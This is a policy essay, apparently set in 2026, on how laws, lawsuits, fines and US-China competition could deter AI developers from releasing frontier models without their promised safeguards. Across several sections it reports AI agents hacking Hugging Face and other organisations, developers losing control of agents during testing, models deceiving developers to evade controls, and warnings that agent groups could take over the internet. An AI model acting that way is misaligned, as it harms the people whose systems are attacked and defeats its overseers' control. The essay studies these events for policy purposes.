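The Accord carries no legal penalty, so better detection alone would not add a legal deterrent. The remaining deterrent is damage to the company's reputation, which depends on outsiders hearing about the failure. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of finding that a company went ahead without its safeguards, and a 10% chance of being able to publish the finding. Outsiders would then learn of it 9% of the time, and the damage would have to be about 11 times what the company gained by racing to deter it. If the company had to publish every audit, damage slightly larger than the gain would be enough. A duty to publish would therefore be the easiest way to strengthen the Accord.

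The Accord could do more if the developers are in a stag hunt, where even a small penalty makes restraint easier. But rivals would still have to see whether a company was holding back, and the Accord doesn't require its auditors to check that.

Warner's bill would mainly raise the chance of detection, since forty-five days of access would give testers time to find a missing safeguard before the public used the model. Carson (2026), who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case for mandatory incident reports in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*. Carson points out that OpenAI decided whether and when METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack, and what they could look at. Mandatory reports would also make silence about an incident a separate offence, which would make developers more willing to admit what went wrong.

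Detecting a missing safeguard won't deter a developer unless the consequences are serious enough. If testers had an 80% chance of catching the violation, and the penalty were the $1 million per violation in the Great American AI Act, the expected penalty would be $800,000. Any developer that stood to gain more than that would still race. Similarly, the bill for testing by the National Security Agency allows 21 days for the tests, but the company could release the model whether or not the agency had finished.

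Fines and suspensions differ greatly in financial cost. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, or about $55 million a day.

| Bill | Sanction | What it could cost such a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | $1 million per violation | About 26 minutes of revenue |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | $1 million a day, and a ban on deploying the model | $365 million a year in fines, more if the ban stopped sales |
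| FRONTIER Act | Suspension of a model for 90 days at a time, renewable | About $4.9 billion for each 90 days, if the order stopped all sales |

A one in ten chance of a single 90-day suspension on those terms carries an expected loss of about $490 million, equal to 490 certain fines of $1 million. A suspension would usually cover only one model, so the true figure would be lower, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower for the fine to be the bigger threat. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that a company keeps for internal use. A rule that applies only at release, such as Warner's 45-day rule, gives a developer a reason to keep its most dangerous model unreleased, where it can still speed up the company's research.

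### When the government punishes a limit

Federal pressure can also weaken developers' safety limits. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced at the end of February 2026 that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on American systems. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

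Hegseth reportedly also wanted tighter restrictions on Claude Mythos. That is consistent with his position if he thought the government, not the company, should decide who uses a powerful model and for what.

The limits in dispute were restrictions on a customer, not capability thresholds. But a developer deciding whether to keep any unpopular limit would learn from the episode that the government may punish it for doing so. Suppose the government takes one point from a company that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, this doubles the advantage of racing from one point to two, so a regulator would need an expected penalty above two to outweigh it. In the stag hunt, holding back is then worth 4p − 1, where p is the chance that the rival also holds back, while racing is still worth p + 2. Holding back is therefore never the better choice, and it equals racing only when the rival is certain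 to hold back.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon may treat a supplier as a security risk because of its terms of use.

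Emil Michael, who publicly argued the Pentagon's side of the dispute, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines. A company in Anthropic's position might reasonably wonder whether being candid with the task force would help or harm it.

### Whether Washington can act in time

The fourth premise of the hopeful argument about open admissions is that governments have the means to act in time. The executive branch can act fast. Hegseth excluded a supplier without needing a new law. In June, according to Jordan Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. Even the Accord came only 17 days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace.

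The government acted quickly but not consistently. In August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about its "haphazard" responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If developers can't predict a penalty, they can't plan around it or rely on it to restrain their rivals. The administration had also missed its own deadlines, including one for the Commerce Department to publish a review of state AI laws, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

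Congress could write a steady rule, but it has been slow. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), and members went home to campaign. Amodei had warned that month that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. On that estimate, the danger could begin as early as about ten weeks after Congress meets in early January.

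The Democrats' victory in November makes a bill more likely to reach a vote but not much more likely to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A strong federal law before 2029 therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes. The Republicans who want such a law, including Hawley and Kennedy, have not yet persuaded enough of their colleagues.

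The prospect of a law may still affect developers sooner. DuPont gave up CFCs partly because it expected tighter controls. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. But a treaty already bound DuPont's rivals. The AI developers' accord has no penalties, and the president says he doesn't want to regulate them, so an executive could sensibly bet on at least two more years without a binding federal limit.

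The fourth premise is therefore only partly true in Washington. The government can impose a serious penalty on a developer within days, but by early December it had not used that power to make any developer keep to its own capability thresholds. In its hardest fight over a limit, the government was trying to get the limit removed.

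## What existing laws and courts can do

States, the European Union and private plaintiffs can act against a developer without waiting for Congress. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year trains its models in San Francisco and sells them in New York and Europe. It announces that its new model has passed a threshold in its safety framework and that the required safeguards aren't ready, but that it will finish and release the model anyway because its rivals aren't stopping.

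### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to PolicyRisk, they must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason for it.

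The imagined company would break SB 53 by continuing without the safeguards, because it would no longer be following its framework. The announcement would not itself be an offence, because it is true, and SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and misstatements about compliance with the framework. It would mainly serve as evidence of the breach. If the framework had a competitor clause and the company had met its conditions, the company would not be in breach.

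The company could avoid most of the liability by amending its framework first. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but doesn't set how strict the safeguards must be. The company could drop the requirement one day, release the model the next, and publish the new text and its reason up to 30 days later. In the meantime, it would have to avoid implying that the old text still applied. It might not need to amend anything if the promise it was breaking appeared only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and attached no binding safeguards to the risk levels in it.

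SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a halt. Only the attorney general can sue under it, for up to $1 million per violation. He could also argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice, which judges can stop under California's Unfair Competition Law. The company would reply that the legislature had chosen a capped fine as the remedy.

A vague framework also protects a company. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous wording of OpenAI's framework, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The company in the imagined case couldn't rely on vague wording, because it had said publicly exactly what was missing.

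SB 53 may be more useful against a company that says nothing. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and must report critical safety incidents. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide, describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. The text enacted in 2025 is narrower on loss of control, which it counts only if someone is hurt, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither description covers passing a threshold without safeguards.

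Employees who assess or manage these risks may report a violation, or a serious danger to the public, without breaking company rules. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. Incident reports and risk summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymous, combined figures. Officials could therefore know about a breach for months while voters and rival companies did not, and it would never become common knowledge.

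*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In the imagined case, SB 53 wouldn't stop the release, but it would serve that aim reasonably well, since the state would learn what the company had promised and what it had changed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not apply until 1 January 2027, so a developer that made the announcement before then would face no liability under it. From that date, large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Going ahead without the promised safeguards would then be unlawful for the same reason as in California, and a developer could probably avoid breaking the law in the same way, by amending its framework first.

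The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks permitted it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators would change it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban and followed California's law much more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended version also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

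New York's act still gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department, which already supervises banks and insurers, might use that authority to require more detailed frameworks, which would make a breach easier to prove. But a rule that restored the deleted ban would invite a lawsuit.

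### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is stricter because some of its requirements don't depend on the developer's promises. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. These providers must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

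Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it. Signatories write a framework with criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin. They commit to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks meet those criteria.

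The imagined company would probably break the act by releasing its model in Europe. The missing safeguards might have gone beyond what the law demands, but the company would have trouble arguing this after calling them necessary. Amending the framework would help it much less than in California, because the duty to mitigate would remain and the company would have to show the amended version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

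Its excuse about rivals would not help much either. The act has no exception for a developer whose competitors are careless. The code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, but the reference model's risks must themselves be acceptable. A reckless rival's model therefore wouldn't qualify. A company might instead write a comparison with its rivals into its criteria, as some frameworks already do, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that comparison.

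Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. This is the only one of the three laws that expressly lets a regulator keep a model off a market.

That power might not extend to a training run in San Francisco. The act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and this company could keep its new model out of Europe while using it at home to speed up its research. A similar question has already come up. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a summary of a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagreed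 about whether the act applied.

### What the fines amount to

| Law | Is going ahead unlawful? | Does amending first avoid liability? | Who could order a halt? | Maximum fine for the imagined company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if its framework requires the safeguards | Mostly | Nobody under the law itself | $1 million per violation, or 26 minutes of revenue |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, on the same condition | Probably | Nobody under the law itself | $1 million, then $3 million, or 26 and 79 minutes |
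| EU AI Act | Probably, if it releases the model in Europe | Only in part | The Commission, for sales in the EU | 3% of worldwide annual revenue: $600 million, or 11 days |

Suppose waiting three months for the safeguards would cost the company a tenth of its sales in that period, or $500 million. The state fines would be too small to affect the decision, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. The European fine could affect it only if the company thought it had more than an 83% chance of paying the maximum. The company is unlikely to think so for a first offence, because the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

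Losing European customers would be a greater threat. If a fifth of the company's sales came from the EU and all its products there relied on the new model, each month without those sales would cost it about $333 million.

### Promises as deception, danger as nuisance

Judges can use much older laws to order a company to change its conduct. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and doesn't mention SB 53.

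Bonta's first main argument is that OpenAI deceived people. He says it assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. His second is that testing such models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance because it endangers everyone with a computer on the internet. The term covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or use of property.

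If a company openly admitted breaching its safety framework, the admission would help to show that its earlier promises were misleading, but customers who signed up after hearing it could hardly claim that the company had deceived them. A company is therefore most exposed to deception claims if it breaches its framework secretly. An open admission is no defence to a nuisance claim, and it could strengthen the claim by proving that the company knew of the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was harmful. Courts elsewhere are more reluctant. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because it thought legislators should set policy of that kind.

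OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's complaint that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The company did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Subpoenas can reveal facts a developer hasn't volunteered, but here the state had to sue while still seeking most of those facts.

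### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, had sued five developers in the same court on 12 November: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and, according to Bot Mutiny, list five practices they consider unlawful:

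- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves;
- building superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

The hacking claim is probably the strongest, since breaking into computers is already illegal and the incidents have happened, but the companies will say they never meant their models to do it. No statute forbids building general intelligence. To stop that work, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that it is a nuisance before the worst harm has occurred, and judges usually want evidence that a future harm is likely.

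The plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the companies' own executives to show this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". After listing dangers that developers have described, the plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." An executive who now called the danger imaginary would have to explain those remarks. A specific admission about missing safeguards would help the plaintiffs even more, so every developer's lawyers have a reason to advise against making one.

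The nonprofits also have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They claim that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

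No defendant had filed a response by 13 November. Besides disputing the nuisance claim, the companies are likely to argue that the legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier development rather than ban it. The plaintiffs can reply that regulating an activity doesn't make every way of doing it lawful. A harder objection to answer is that California judges sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated economic policy, which a freeze on five of the world's most valuable companies would require them to do.

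### Florida's request

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and what the company had said about its safety. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it depended on a federal children's privacy law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September.

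On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that his lawyers treated Altman's support for a slower pace as consent, writing that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The lawyers also cited the attack on Hugging Face and attempts by OpenAI's agents to get into government websites.

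OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, but it resumed within days. A judge may see less urgency in ordering a company to stop training when it has already paused, so even a short pause can be a useful defence. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the motion was still pending on 12 November, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it.

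Judges also normally limit an injunction to the harm a plaintiff is likely to prove, so proof that ChatGPT misled parents would support an order about ChatGPT much better than one about unreleased models. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms to users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to show that reliably, so such an order could become an indefinite ban.

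A judge would find it easier to hold the imagined company to its own framework. The company would already have defined the threshold, named the safeguards and admitted that they were missing, so the court wouldn't have to invent a safety standard. This gives the company another reason to rewrite the framework first. The old text would still be evidence of what the company once thought necessary, but a judge could no longer simply order the company to keep its promises.

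OpenAI told both Florida and California that it wanted standards for the whole industry. The objection is self-serving but has some force, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to overtake it. The nonprofits' suit avoids this problem among its five defendants, because a court order could bind them all. With such an order, they also wouldn't need to agree on a slowdown among themselves, which is what consumers accuse four of them of doing in the antitrust suit described earlier.

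### Shareholders

Investors can also sue a developer that has sold shares to the public. The Securities Act of 1933 allows this if the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially untrue statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The sums can be far larger than a regulator's fine. If the imagined company had sold 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price fell to $70 after its announcement, buyers could claim up to $30 a share, or $3 billion. The company could reduce this by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. If the shares stayed above $100, buyers could claim nothing.

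The investors would also have to show that the prospectus was misleading when it took effect. Their case would be strong if the company had promised to keep the safeguards while its executives were already planning to release without them, but weak if the executives had changed their minds later. Statements of opinion are harder to challenge. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Much of what a developer tells investors about thresholds is opinion, including Anthropic's statement that it had met its automated-research threshold because of what it expected from future models.

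These rules do encourage candour. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. During its share sale, Anthropic corrected a warning of this kind. The warning said that the company might notice an acceleration in its research too late, and Anthropic added that this had already happened. It also warned, in a passage the nonprofits quote, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

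But securities law protects investors' money. A company that clearly warned investors it might release models without its planned safeguards would have a good defence if they sued over such a release. Shareholders could lose more from a pause than from such a release, and they could also sue over a pause if the company had not disclosed that it might happen.

### Federal attempts to override the states

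In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The government would have to convince a court that a state law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution, and a conflict with federal law is difficult to argue while Congress has passed no comparable safety law.

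Congress could override state laws directly. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to do so in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out of the final bill. Several federal proposals in 2026 revived the idea.

The effect of a federal override on the imagined case depends on its wording. If Congress displaced only state laws written for frontier AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would no longer apply, but the suits over nuisance and deception could continue. A judge could most readily order a halt under the older laws behind those suits, so developers have a strong reason to ask for an override that covers them too. The federal judge who returned Florida's case in September decided only that it belonged in state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's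 Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). OpenAI can still argue there that federal law blocks some of the claims.

A broad override would also require members of the president's own party to give up their lawsuits in return for a federal standard that Congress has not yet written. Uthmeier is a Republican, as are most of the attorneys general who sued in October.

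## Rivals in other countries

A judge in San Francisco could order OpenAI to stop training a model, but would have no power over DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Opponents of limits on AI therefore object that pressure on American developers only hands their lead to China. The objection has four steps:

1. Outside pressure binds only domestic developers.
2. Foreign developers will not slow down.
3. The lead over them is so short that they would soon take it.
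4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the slowdown avoids.

Dario Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts much of this argument. In his September essay, quoted by Berkowitz, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He thought that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

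### What domestic limits cost

American laws and lawsuits mostly bind companies that work or sell in the United States. The EU's AI Act reaches further, because it covers any developer that offers a model in Europe, including a Chinese one.

A limit that binds only American developers need not reduce their lead over China much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would use up 1% or 2% of it, leaving an advantage of about 9.8 to one. The estimate excludes a pause, which would reduce the lead far more, but most people who discuss a pause want China to join it. The objection that safety limits would make America lose the race is strongest against proposals like Bernie Sanders's, which would stop American developers whatever China did.

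Models that anyone can download are a harder problem for domestic limits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests that SaferAI, a nonprofit, ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the dangerous requests in the tests. Filters that block such requests on American models therefore keep an ability from attackers only for about as long as those models stay ahead.

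Those months are still useful if defenders spend them repairing software, but published fixes can also help attackers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a later Z.ai model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

Safeguards against losing control of an American model are useful whatever Chinese companies release. Imran Khalid points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face involved no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. If OpenAI had tested more slowly that summer, no foreign rival would have caused the incident instead.

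### Whether Chinese developers would slow down

Some Chinese researchers justify their work by pointing to their competitors, as American ones do. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes specialised code at DeepSeek and expects AI to match him within six months to a year. He continues because, if he obstructed training, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He also wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

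China's leading developers have promised less than their American rivals. In July 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had no safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged through an industry association to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more transparent. The pledge set no capability threshold at which a company must stop.

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework much closer to American ones. It has "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. But the laboratory is a research institute, and its framework doesn't bind the companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

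China's government could hold Chinese developers to safety limits. Since 2023 it has required companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, mainly to control the content the models produce. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training as well as release, but it is unclear from the announcement whether they will include a threshold at which developers must stop.

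The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Its publication there suggests that at least some people in power in China take the danger seriously.

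Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is also courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which gives it a reason to keep releasing strong models. Beijing distrusts American talk of safety too. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes a post on an account linked to China's state broadcaster that accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to use safety in much the same way against its American rivals.

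Chinese developers would therefore probably not stop just because American ones had. Beijing might make them stop in return for an American halt, but Washington hasn't tested this by offering one.

### How long the lead is

On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from benchmark scores. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in the first part of the year.

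The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, but it may be closing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The measured gap depends on the choice of test as well as the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

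All of these estimates compare downloadable models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies may be keeping their best models closed. Anthropic and OpenAI certainly hold stronger models than they have released, and a slowdown would have to cover those unreleased models too.

By these estimates, Amodei's rule allows democracies acting alone only a short slowdown. If Chinese developers carry on at full speed, American developers would have three extra months for safety research by Raschka's overall figure, or six or seven by Epoch AI's figure for hacking. Both are shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

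Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, because a company can get close to the leaders partly by copying them but must do more of its own research to pass them. China could therefore close almost all of the gap without taking the lead.

### Chips and copying

The United States could extend the lead by slowing Chinese developers. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department had just restricted access to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major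 releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely.

Even a modest effect from chip controls would help a slowdown. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and drop to half speed. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up in six months, and the Americans have gained three months. If chip controls hold the Chinese to 80% of full speed, they take ten months to catch up, and the Americans gain five. If the controls hold them to half speed, they never catch up. Moonshot's forecast would amount to half speed if each release improved by as much as before.

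Blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, should lengthen the lead while everyone is racing. But it could backfire in a slowdown, because a rival that has learned to manage without copying no longer slows down when the leaders do. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In November, one American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

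Amodei's essay proposed a global slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. Both restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reply. To Beijing, the plan looks like a request to accept permanent inferiority. Japan resented the battleship ratio of 1922 for the same reason and eventually abandoned it.

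Anthropic defends the controls by arguing that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that they will keep their advantage in computing power unless they squander it. Washington could also bargain with the controls, for example by licensing more chips in return for inspections, but this would work only if China still wanted the chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Foreign inspectors would also find Chinese-made chips harder to count than imported ones.

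### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Stefan Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

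The best reply is that a small lead could grow. If AI takes over AI research, the first company to reach that point may improve its models faster than the company behind it, and a lead of weeks could become too large for anyone to close. Amodei's fear of AI that builds its own successors is therefore a stronger reason both to slow down and to avoid falling behind.

Suppose an American slowdown would cut the chance of an American-made catastrophe from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 25%. It would remove four percentage points of one danger and add 15 of the other, so it would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than about 27% as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is half as bad should oppose the slowdown, even if they agree with safety researchers about the 10% risk. A joint slowdown would avoid most of this trade-off, because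 the 15 extra points come from China continuing alone.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI, but not on the speed of its development. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start discussions on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

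Later that month Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged that AI remain "under human control", while President Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent expected that dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue has taken place.

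An incident channel could help if a group of AI agents escaped and attacked computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise suspect the other. But as of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither the channel nor this agreement would stop a company from training its next model.

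### The Manchester Compact

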